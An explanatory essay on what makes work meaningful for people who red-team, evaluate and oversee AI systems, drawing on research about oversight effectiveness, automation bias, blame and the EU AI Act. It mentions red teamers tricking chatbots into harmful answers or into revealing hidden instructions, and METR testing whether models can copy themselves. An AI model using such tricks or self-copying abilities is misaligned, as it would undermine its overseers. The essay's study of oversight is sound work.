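# Meaningful work for people who evaluate and red-team AI systems

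## The jobs and what makes work meaningful

AI companies, governments and organisations that use AI systems employ people to find out what those systems do wrong. Evaluation means using planned tests to measure what a system can do or how it behaves. Red teaming means acting as an adversary or a careless user to find ways a system fails or does harm. Human oversight is the assigned task of monitoring a system and intervening when its behaviour requires it. A reviewer is anyone who checks a system's outputs or logs, whatever their job title.

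*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red teaming" to the US military, which told some of its own forces to play the enemy in wargames. The colour refers to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy during the Cold War. Security specialists then borrowed the term for teams that break into information systems to rehearse a theft or an attack. Its meaning widened again with generative AI, which produces text or images on request. A red teamer may still look for security holes, but may also spend the day trying to get a chatbot to give hateful, pornographic or false answers before a member of the public does, and recording what worked so that engineers can strengthen the safeguards.

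### Five groups of workers

The large AI companies have flagship red teams that do this work full-time. Smaller-scale red teaming also happens throughout product development, and the people who do it may work in a responsible-AI group, a trust-and-safety division or the legal department. Red teamers decide which harms to look for, write the prompts, read the answers and record the failures. In the early years they often also had to draw up their own lists of harms, because the design teams did not yet know what to test for. Gillespie and colleagues point out that these employees have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, and that non-disclosure agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public.

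Outside experts join for a single campaign and write up what they find. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 experts, most of whom had a background in trust and safety or cybersecurity, to test it. The company gets specialist knowledge without hiring anyone, and according to Gillespie and colleagues, the experts tend to be rewarded with reputation, job opportunities or free credits for using the model. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned exercise that imitates this kind of assignment, in which a small group with a shared specialism tries to make a popular chatbot misbehave and then writes a one-page report.

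Independent evaluators are organisations that test other people's models, and their staff are closer to experimental scientists. A TIME reporter described the daily work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, soon after it became independent in December 2023, when it had 20 employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop such tests and partly because she expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside. The staff wanted to know whether a model could act on its own, for instance by earning money, buying computing power and copying itself. To give the model every advantage they could, they looked for the prompts that brought out its best performance, supplied it with tools, and trained it further on component skills such as searching through many files. These tests help them judge what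 the model can do, because a model that fails with all this help will probably fail without it. A newer version of the job is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems.

Contract raters write, grade or attack model outputs for a vendor or platform, which pays them and sells the results to the AI company. In an early Anthropic project, several hundred crowdworkers without training in the task produced graded conversations by trying to make a chatbot behave badly and then judging for themselves how harmful its answers were. Gillespie and colleagues see companies shifting more red teaming to such vendors, often overseas, where it is harder to trace and protect the workers.

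The remaining group is professionals who oversee a deployed system in their own field, such as a radiologist who checks what software has flagged on a mammogram. They work for the hospital, court or university that uses the system, and they produce corrections, overrides and feedback. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had people with a background in psychology or computer science try this kind of oversight. The participants received a model answer and 82 student answers that an AI system had already graded, and had 20 minutes to find the mistakes. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

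Volunteers also red-team AI systems, as more than 2,000 did at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. But a weekend event is not a job, so the questions about contracts, health and careers discussed below hardly arise there.

### In the loop and on the loop

A tester's place in the process determines what the tester can change. Engineers and lawyers often speak loosely of a human "in" or "on" the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can step in to prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. Even where the difference looks like a detail of the software, it determines what happens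 when the reviewer is away. A system that needs the reviewer's approval stops, while one that acts unless the reviewer vetoes within a set time carries on.

A reviewer who lets every output pass is a harder case. If an output needs the reviewer's signature, the reviewer is in the loop, however routine the signature. If it does not, watching makes no causal difference to that output. Baum and Laux still do not call the watching idle, because the reviewer would have stopped a defective output. That is little comfort after a shift in which nothing went wrong, which is one reason useful oversight can feel empty.

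Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for a person on the loop who has had systematic preparation, can consciously monitor and intervene, and is there to reduce the risk substantially. Someone whose job is only to approve outputs can do it by rubber-stamping, which means approving them routinely without independent judgment, but this provides no oversight. Baum and Laux think the difference matters legally. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and on a plain reading a perfunctory human click is enough to avoid the restriction, but it does not meet the EU AI Act's requirement for effective oversight of high-risk systems. One person may hold both roles, and then has to judge a process they are also running. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem, which an organisation can ease by adding a second overseer at another level who takes no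 part in the daily decisions.

They also distinguish oversight by its timing:

- In live oversight ("synchronous" in their terms) the reviewer can intervene before an output takes effect. A reviewer who goes through the day's decisions in a batch before anyone releases them still counts as live, only with a delay.
- In after-the-fact oversight ("asynchronous") the reviewer reads logs of what has already happened. The correction comes too late for today's user and can only change how the system treats later ones.
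- In advance oversight ("anticipatory") a person sets the limits within which the system may act, looks at how it behaves in use, and revises them. A limit that nobody can revisit is ordinary design.

One person can combine several of these positions, as in their example of a self-driving car. The driver confirms each lane change (in the loop), can override the car's route (live), and can adjust the emergency brake's sensitivity (in advance, because the braking happens too fast for anyone to correct).

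Baum and Laux confine their scheme to systems in operation, so strictly speaking it does not cover a red teamer who works before release. The causal test is still useful for such jobs if one treats the decision to release as the process. An evaluator can hold up the release if the company cannot ship without their report. If the company ships on a fixed date and reads the report afterwards, the evaluator can at best improve the next model. Identical tests would therefore not have the same worth in these two positions.

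### What "meaningful" covers

Researchers mostly define meaningful work by how the worker sees it. *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It* (Nikolova and Cnossen, 2020) defines it as activities that people view as purposeful and worthwhile. This definition suits a survey, but a tester can overestimate or underestimate how useful a test is. Someone creating such a job, or deciding whether to take it, needs a definition that requires the work both to be worth doing and to be experienced that way by the person doing it.

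How meaningful work feels may not match what it accomplishes. Suppose a red teamer spends three months writing clever prompts that trick a model into revealing its hidden instructions. She enjoys the puzzle and her colleagues admire the result, but the product team never runs the prompts, so her work changes nothing. Now suppose an evaluator wrote a test of dangerous chemical knowledge two years ago and has run it on every new version of a model since. The model always fails, and he is sick of the test and thinks it pointless, because he does not know that the release committee looks at his result first. The red teamer needs either someone who will use her prompts or a different project. The evaluator's test should stay as it is, but someone should tell him how the committee uses it.

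Job satisfaction differs from meaningfulness because it is a general judgment of a job that also reflects pay, conditions and expectations. A contract rater may be content with the money and the hours while believing that nobody reads the grades, whereas nurses and teachers often report that their conditions are hard but their work matters. Nikolova and Cnossen found a correlation of only 0.33 between meaningfulness and satisfaction with working conditions (1 would mean that the two always move together). They also relay a warning that people get used to bad jobs and then say they are satisfied with them. A manager therefore learns rather little from a survey in which raters say they are satisfied.

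Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, also distinguishes the perceived social value of a job from its meaningfulness, since work can matter to a person without serving society. These distinctions are harder to find in data. She asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge imaginary workplaces, and when AI replaced human supervisors in safety monitoring, ratings of job satisfaction, meaningfulness and social value all fell, by 0.15, 0.11 and 0.10 standard deviations. However, her respondents were picturing workers monitored by AI, which is the opposite of a reviewer's position. Perceived social value also doesn't establish a job's actual social value, because that depends on what would have happened without the work, which a questionnaire can't measure.

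### Three psychological needs

The most common explanation of why some work feels meaningful comes from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people have basic needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, and work feels meaningful only when it meets them. Competence is the sense of being able to handle difficult tasks and so contribute to something. Autonomy is having a say in what one does and how. Relatedness is mutual care between a worker and the people around them. In Nikolova and Cnossen's summary of the theory, people whose job meets these needs only in part will work for the money without finding purpose in the tasks, and people whose job meets none of them are unwilling to work, whatever the pay.

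Nikolova and Cnossen tested this on 48,420 employees in 30 European countries, using survey rounds from 2005, 2010 and 2015. They scored meaningfulness from 0 to 100 based on two statements, that one's job is useful and that it gives a feeling of work well done. All the factors in their statistical model together explained only about a fifth of the differences in meaningfulness between people. The three needs accounted for about 60% of that fifth, or roughly 12% of the total variation. The paper's headline figure of 60% is therefore a share of the variation the model explains, not of all the variation in meaningfulness.

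The comparison between factors is more informative. The needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness together counted for about 4.6 times as much as pay, benefits, job insecurity, career prospects and working hours combined. Income and benefits accounted for less than half a percent of the explained variation. Relatedness had the strongest association with meaningfulness. With the fullest set of controls, ten more points of support from colleagues and bosses went with 1.7 more points of meaningfulness, compared with 1.3 for autonomy and 0.4 for competence. However, the survey items used to measure competence correlated poorly with one another, so the low figure may understate the importance of that need. These results are all correlations. People who care about meaning probably seek out jobs that offer it, and people who find their work meaningful may get on better with their colleagues.

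The result applies better to salaried AI evaluators than to freelance raters. The main sample leaves out self-employed people because the interviewers did not ask them about colleagues and bosses. In a separate analysis of 6,661 self-employed people, higher income was associated with more meaningfulness, and more strongly than among employees. Farmers and shopkeepers also differ from platform workers, but the findings don't justify telling a badly paid rater that money doesn't matter.

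Nikolova and Cnossen recount experiments by Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) that are directly relevant to the red teamer whose prompts nobody ran. People did small jobs such as assembling Lego figures, and the experimenters either acknowledged the finished product or destroyed it. People worked more, and for less money, when the experimenters acknowledged what they had made.

### The SMART model

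Work design, the branch of psychology that studies how tasks and responsibilities affect the people who have them, tries to identify what an employer can change to meet people's need for competence. *The SMART model of work design* (Parker and Knight, 2024) sorts the field's findings into five characteristics of good work, whose initials give the model its name.

| Characteristic | What belongs to it | An example from testing AI |
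|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied tasks and skills, information to process, problems to solve | A red teamer has to invent a new line of attack because engineers have closed off the old one. |
| Mastery | Feedback from the job and from other people, a clear role | An evaluator who reports a failure hears a week later whether the repair held. |
| Autonomous | Control over decisions, timing and methods | A reviewer chooses which of several hundred logs to read, and when. |
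| Relational | Social support, significance of the task for others, contact with those who benefit | A nurse who checks an AI triage tool discusses odd cases with colleagues and meets the patients. |
| Tolerable | Little overload, little conflict between roles or between work and home | A contract rater has a quota that fits into the paid hours. |

Parker and Knight tested this grouping on 1,107 workers and found it again in a second sample of 709. They then surveyed 573 people three times, and each characteristic predicted later job satisfaction, either directly or through an intermediate factor such as meaningfulness. In a small sample of 108 employees, some of the scores also matched leaders' ratings of their performance. The labels vary a little. On Transformative Work Design's *SMART Work Design* page, the A stands for "agency" and the T for "tolerable demands". Writers on AI oversight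 also tend to discuss meaning under "stimulating", whereas Parker and Knight put task significance under "relational".

Researchers have already applied the model to AI oversight. After the grading exercise, Faas and colleagues asked participants what they had lacked. Participants wanted to know exactly what their role was, see how the AI reached its grades, contribute something that counted, and talk with other reviewers and with the AI. The first two wishes belong under mastery and the last under relational. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that badly designed work can cause oversight itself to fail, because a bored reviewer who sees no purpose in the task will stop checking properly. If they are right, employers have a safety reason to care about meaning, in addition to staff welfare.

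### How much anyone knows about these workers

Researchers know far less about the five groups than about European employees at large. Writing about red teamers inside companies in 2024, Zhang and colleagues said that few studies, if any, had examined red teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hid the practice. Gillespie and colleagues' essay is still one of the fullest descriptions of who does this work, but they say it isn't based on any particular empirical study. Research since then has been mostly qualitative.

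Public accounts of outside experts give their numbers and professional backgrounds but very little about how they experienced the work or what happened to their reports. Journalists have written about independent evaluators, for example in a TIME portrait in which four METR researchers talk in Berkeley. The portrait describes what such people do and why one of them left a large company, but it cannot show what the job is like after three years.

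Evidence on contract raters comes largely from research on people in similar jobs. Content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media, have been doing comparable work for longer, and Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that repeated exposure to such material causes psychological harm. This finding probably also applies to raters and red teamers who handle the same material, although red teamers help to create it. It doesn't show whether grading answers feels worthwhile.

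The most direct evidence on meaning comes from professionals who oversee a system in their own field, but even this evidence covers very few people. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors had to review five conversations a week alongside teaching and marking. If the reviewing was lonely, they still had contact with their students, which a full-time reviewer may not have. Faas and colleagues describe most earlier experiments as short laboratory studies that cover only some of the five characteristics. The two exceptions they name are a year-long study of AI in radiation oncology and interviews with developers who oversee software agents.

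## Deciding whether the job needs a person

A job is dispensable if removing it wouldn't change any outcome that matters. Before designing the daily task or writing a contract, an employer can check for this by asking whether anything is left to find, whether this person can find it, and whether finding it would change anything. If any answer is no, the testing achieves nothing, even if the colleagues are pleasant and the pay is good.

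A reassuring test result also counts as a finding, as long as an alarming one would have led to a different decision.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, they are able to take that action, they know that the risk is coming and what would help, and they want to help. This gives four conditions:

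- Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access means that the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a remedy.
- Self-control means that the person can decide on a course of action and follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the interests of users and others.

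Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for an effective overseer. One of them, causal power, determines whether a finding changes anything, and the other three determine whether the reviewer will find the problem. The conditions don't cover whether an overseer is necessary, so a reviewer could meet all four while watching a system that no longer makes mistakes.

A reviewer without causal power can only watch. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the person's input by default. A real option that nobody would want to use, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as power. The university tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed came close to having no such power. The project used their feedback to update the assistant only once, because their lecturer wanted to check its quality before exposing students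 to a changed assistant. This was a sensible precaution, but the tutors kept doubting that their corrections mattered, even after the researchers had improved the interface. Faas and colleagues concluded that interface design can't make up for a missing link between a correction and the system's behaviour.

How much power an overseer needs depends on the system. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem to the supplier.

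A person without epistemic access can intervene but doesn't know when to. A contract rater without medical training can only guess when grading advice on drug interactions. Reviewers don't need complete knowledge, and selecting their cases well can partly make up for what they don't know. In hiring, for example, a tool could filter out the cases where the AI clearly assessed the applicant fairly, so the reviewer has time to study the rest.

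Self-control can fail because of the task. Sterz and colleagues imagine a job overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person can't help daydreaming. They count this as ineffective oversight in the same way as if the overseer were drunk or badly short of sleep. (The section on keeping reviewers attentive and skilled deals with loss of attention.)

People can also have the wrong intentions without malice. A personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct the software's unfairness may face a conflict if the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper. A reviewer who has to write a report after every override, but not after an approval, has a reason to approve. People in badly designed jobs sometimes override correct outputs just to feel needed, so creating a job with too little to do can be worse than not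 creating one.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting requires. They derived the conditions from theory and didn't test them on overseers. The conditions are therefore most useful for working out why a job is empty, while numbers are better for judging how empty it is.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An AI system produces 10,000 outputs a week, and 50 of them (0.5%) are harmful. An automated monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones, which leaves 5. A reviewer reads 1,000 outputs a week and detects 60% of the failures she sees.

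If she reads a random tenth of the outputs, her sample contains an average of 0.5 missed failures a week, and she finds 0.3. If she instead reads the same number of outputs selected for risk, such as long conversations about medication, and they contain 4 of the 5 missed failures, she finds 2.4 a week. If the organisation acts on half of what she finds, it acts on 0.15 failures a week in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

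| Per week | Random tenth | Targeted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures in her sample | 0.5 | 4 |
| Failures she finds | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Findings that lead to a change | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Chance that she finds nothing | 73% | 3% |

Each result is the product of the failures left over, the share of them in her sample, her detection rate and the share of findings that the organisation acts on, so if any of these is zero, the result is too. Effort seems better spent on selection, which multiplies the random figure by eight, than on training, which would lift it only from 0.3 to 0.45 if it raised her detection rate from 60% to 90%. If engineers improved the monitor to catch 99% of harmful outputs, a targeted sample with the same share of the missed failures would yield only one finding a month.

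The last row of the table shows what the job is like. With the random sample, she finds nothing in almost three out of four weeks, although she works as hard and as well as she does with the targeted sample.

The random sample is still useful. Over a year she would find about 16 failures in it. From that count, the fraction of the outputs she read, and a rough idea of how many failures she overlooks, she can estimate that the monitor misses about 5 a week. A targeted sample can't give this estimate, because nobody knows in advance what share of the failures it contains. It also misses any kind of failure that its designer didn't think of. An employer might therefore give most of her hours to targeted reading and keep some for random checks, and should tell her what the random checks are for.

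The example treats all failures as equal and leaves out the harmless outputs that she blocks by mistake. With a random sample, she prompts about eight changes a year. That may well justify a salary if each change stops a chatbot from telling patients to double their heart medication, but probably not if each one only corrects an insult. When a reviewer finds nothing for months, the system may be clean or she may be missing its failures. An employer can find out which by placing known failures among the real cases.

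### Approval without judgment

A reviewer who approves everything has a detection rate of zero, and her only effect is to add her name to the approvals. The job itself often encourages this rubber-stamping. Sterz and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for information oneself, which is especially likely when the system is reliable. Turning to other tasks is then a rational use of time. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call "learned carelessness". The reviewer with the random sample sees nothing go wrong in almost three weeks out of four, which encourages the same habit.

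A person whose name is on the approvals may be blamed if something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

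One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated flight. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports led with the pilots' errors and typically mentioned only further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish traces part of the blame to the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot is considered to have failed.

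Another of Elish's cases involves a job much like an AI tester's. Uber employed a safety driver in Arizona to watch the software of a self-driving test car and brake in an emergency. In March 2018 the car killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The software had not recognised her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software drove. The driver may have been watching a television programme. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

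Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The machine's display had indicated to the technicians that no dose was delivered, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that crumple zones tend to form straight after a well-publicised accident. Unlike the Therac-25 technicians, the operators in her two main cases could see that something was wrong, but they lacked the information or authority to fix it. An AI reviewer would be easy to blame, because the log records exactly what she approved and when. Elish writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She doesn't oppose automation, and credits it with making air travel much safer.

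Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. Someone who lacks one of them can be in a crumple zone without being responsible for anything. People in that position seem to agree. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. A company that adds a powerless reviewer so that somebody is responsible may therefore get someone who doesn't feel responsible but whom everyone else blames.

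### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules requiring a human overseer can make all this worse. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision, such as when a judge sees a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant.

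Green begins with evidence that people do this badly. Police in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system believed them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms, but mostly to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning doesn't reliably help, and it can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Green thinks the task is close to impossible, because agencies buy an algorithm on the grounds that it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

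Requiring oversight that doesn't work gives a false sense of security. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The court doubted the tool's quality, and Green thinks it should have examined the tool instead of relying on the judges.

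The rules also shift blame to frontline workers. When police in Detroit arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, both the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen the system. Green adds that even perfect oversight would not fix an algorithm that is unjust when it works as intended, and would make it harder to argue for getting rid of the algorithm.

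He doesn't conclude that the machines should run alone. He wants agencies to justify in writing why they need the algorithm, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Human operators have caught errors made by automated systems, and Green himself cites a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Some ways of dividing the work also do better than others. In one, the machine proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this was more accurate than letting the person choose freely. Sterz and colleagues also object that nobody can usefully discuss whether oversight works without first defining effective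 oversight.

This last reply has limited force, because if effective oversight is defined as meeting the four conditions, a defender can blame any failure on a missing condition. Green claims that real workplaces rarely meet these conditions and that the rules let agencies proceed anyway. Only evidence from real workplaces can settle that, and he is right to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on the overseer.

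Green's evidence is mainly about professionals who check individual decisions, and he collected it before today's chatbots and software agents. It is little help in judging whether red teamers can find failures before release. Their work is closer to what Green recommends, because it can help establish whether anyone should use the system at all. But his worry about legitimacy applies to them too. A company can point to its red team, just as the court pointed to its judges, even if nobody acted on the red team's report.

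### If a machine could do it as well

A reviewer may accept that her work changes outcomes and still find it pointless, because software could do the same. Her reasoning might go like this:

1. Work is meaningful only if the worker achieves something by it.
2. A worker achieves something only if her own contribution makes a difference to the result.
3. If a machine could do the work equally well, her contribution makes no difference, because the result would have come about without her.
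4. A machine could test or review AI systems as well as she does.
5. Therefore her work is meaningless.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, sympathize with the worry and offer the best way to test the argument. They open with Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion who lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. They judge an achievement by the value of its result, the person's causal contribution (which mustn't be mere luck), the effort, time or training it took, and how voluntary the work was. Automation tends to lower the value of the tasks left to people, reduce the effort they require, and cut the link between the worker and the result. They call the resulting loss an "achievement gap".

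Even so, they think the opening premise is too strong. They regard achievement as one important part of meaningful work, along with community, recognition from colleagues, mastery of skills and autonomy. But they concede that these other goods can seem empty if all one does is staple sheets of paper together, so a job with no achievement at all is hard to make meaningful.

The weak step is inferring what the worker's contribution does from what a machine could do. In Danaher and Nyholm's account, the causal link breaks when a machine takes over the task, but not when a machine could do the task and isn't doing it. A lifeguard who pulls a swimmer out of the water has saved him, even if a second lifeguard was ready to dive in. Whether a job is dispensable likewise depends on what would really happen if it disappeared. If the company would install an equally good automated tester the next day,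 the job is dispensable, but if it would leave the outputs unread, the reviewer makes a difference, whatever software exists elsewhere.

Lee Sedol's reason for despair doesn't apply easily to testing either. Being the best is a large part of the point of a contest, but testing is meant to find failures before they hurt users, and a tester who does that has succeeded even if a better tester exists. A superior machine gives her employer a good reason to change the job, but the work she did last year is no less valuable.

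Whether the premise about machines is true varies from task to task and month to month, as discussed in the section on dividing the work between people and automated testers. Where it is true, keeping the manual version to protect someone's sense of achievement won't work. Danaher and Nyholm point out that making a task arbitrarily harder doesn't earn the worker more credit. A red teamer who types in a thousand prompts that a script could send achieves nothing more through the extra effort.

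Their distinctions also help tell jobs apart. A person who plans what the machines then carry out keeps most of the achievement, as a red teamer does when she decides which weaknesses to explore. A contract rater who follows a platform's instructions prompt by prompt resembles their warehouse worker, who walks the route an algorithm has planned. They compare people who maintain the machines to a touring musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but less valuable than the concert. This comparison fits reviewers less well because it assumes that all the value lies in the product. Safety work is valuable because it prevents harm, and a reviewer can contribute to that directly.

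*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to the two philosophers, accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but argues that achievement gaps are less worrying, because the idea rests on several conceptual ambiguities. Even if automation removes achievement from some jobs, it may not reduce the total, since new tasks such as red teaming also appear.

In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), the anthropologist David Graeber describes a different kind of pointless work, which nobody needs to do whether or not a machine could do it. He defines a bullshit job as one so pointless, unnecessary or harmful that even the person doing it can't justify it, although they feel obliged to pretend otherwise. Two of his types fit AI review well. "Box tickers" allow an organisation to claim that it does something it doesn't do, and "duct tapers" keep patching a fault that the organisation ought to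 repair. A reviewer who corrects the same error every week because no engineer will fix its cause is a duct taper. Her corrections help users, so her job is still needed, but fixing the cause could make it unnecessary.

Graeber thought such jobs were very common, and cited a 2015 poll in which 37% of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. The sociologists Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell tested his theory in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (2022), using the same European survey that Nikolova and Cnossen analysed. In 2015, only 4.8% of workers said they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work, down from 7.8% in 2005. The occupations where this answer was most common were mostly not the ones Graeber's theory predicts. Workers who felt this way were more likely to have bad management and a toxic workplace.

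This is good evidence against the claim that a third of employees secretly know their jobs are pointless, although the poll's wording may explain part of the difference, since a job can feel useful without contributing to "the world". It doesn't show that the other 95% of jobs are useful, because the survey measured how people felt. The finding about management is the valuable part for an employer, because a reviewer who says her work is useless may feel that way because her boss never acknowledges it. Before abolishing the job, the employer should work through the kind of calculation shown above and consider whether the boss is the problem.

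### Jobs kept for accountability or law

Some review jobs are worth keeping even if the reviewer rarely catches an error. A patient may want a doctor who has looked at the scan, can explain the decision and will answer for it. A rejected applicant may want to put her case to someone with the power to change the result. These reviewers are valuable because they understand the decision, could have refused it and have to give reasons, so the number of errors they find is a poor measure of their value. But a doctor who has ten seconds per scan and no practical way to disagree can't answer for the decision, even though her signature makes her easier to blame for it.

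A legal requirement complicates the test further. If the law requires an overseer, removing the job matters to the company, which may no longer operate the system, but it may change nothing for the people the system affects. Asking when the overseer last said no, and what happened next, can show whether the job is more than a formality. An overseer who has never said no may have had a good system to watch, so it also helps to ask what would happen if she did.

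The best-known requirement of this kind is Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It applies to the systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and education. It doesn't require anyone to employ red teamers or contract raters, because it concerns oversight while a system is in use. Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the 2024 text that Sterz and colleagues quote, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

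- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

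Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in the list. Overriding and stopping the system require causal power and self-control, and understanding the system and its output requires epistemic access. They also criticise the list as a loose collection that includes both a stop button and a vague demand for understanding. They note that it omits the system's inputs, which an overseer may need to know to judge the output. The Act doesn't define effective oversight, so technical standards and eventually the courts will have to.

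The EU AI Act has almost no equivalent to fitting intentions. Article 14 describes what an overseer must be able to do but not whether she has any reason to do it, so a provider could meet every requirement on the list even if the overseer no longer cared. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Someone considering such a job can ask what these will consist of, and in particular whose permission she would need to stop the system.

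## Designing the reviewer's daily task

A reviewer can have a job that matters and the authority to step in, and still see the work as a chore within weeks. Two studies mentioned earlier suggest how this happens. In 2025, Faas and colleagues asked experienced graders to try a review task and then design the interface they would have preferred. In 2026, Faas and colleagues reported on tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations for three months as part of their ordinary job. For the last few weeks, the tutors had an interface that drew on the graders' ideas.

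### What graders wanted

The twelve graders came from computer science and psychology and worked in groups of three. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to check the AI's work. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds for each, yet most still began by regrading everything. One said the layout looked so much like a pile of exams that she fell back into her old habits.

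When they saw that this couldn't work, they thought of ways to check fewer answers. They could find out where the AI was weak and focus on those areas, such as unusual answers and those given full marks or none. They could also check the answers of students whom a grading mistake would push below the pass mark. Some suggested checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which makes the time pass but probably leaves the hard mistakes uncorrected.

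The reviewers' goals affected how they felt about the work. One computer science student checked the answers with full marks, which seemed the most efficient way to find undeserved points, and felt bad about taking points away from people. Another student in the same group tried to save people from failing because of an AI error, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. An examination office can't let reviewers choose goals by preference, though, because a reviewer who looks only for marks that are too low will leave those that are too high uncorrected.

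The graders asked for a clear role, insight into the AI, a contribution that counted, and contact with others, and their paper mock-ups show what they meant. Two groups left out the button for accepting an individual grade, because it would tempt them to regrade everything. Several groups displayed how certain the AI was, and one participant said she would start with the least certain cases, where her help would be most useful. One group added a "Board of Shame" for funny or bizarre answers, and another presented the AI as a penguin that danced when a good answer came up.

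Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with the SMART model's five characteristics of good work to produce twelve points for designers to consider.

| Characteristic | What to consider | Example from the grading task |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills | A mix of exercise types, answer lengths and kinds of mistake |
| Stimulating | A meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline cases, so that nobody fails unjustly |
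| Mastery | Understanding of the AI | The AI's average certainty for each type of exercise |
| Mastery | Understanding of the role | A button to change a grade, but none to accept it |
| Mastery | Feedback on progress and effect | Point distributions that change as soon as the reviewer intervenes |
| Autonomous | Control over timing | A place to save answers for later |
| Autonomous | Control over method | Ways to sort and group the answers |
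| Relational | Contact with peers | A way to share interesting answers |
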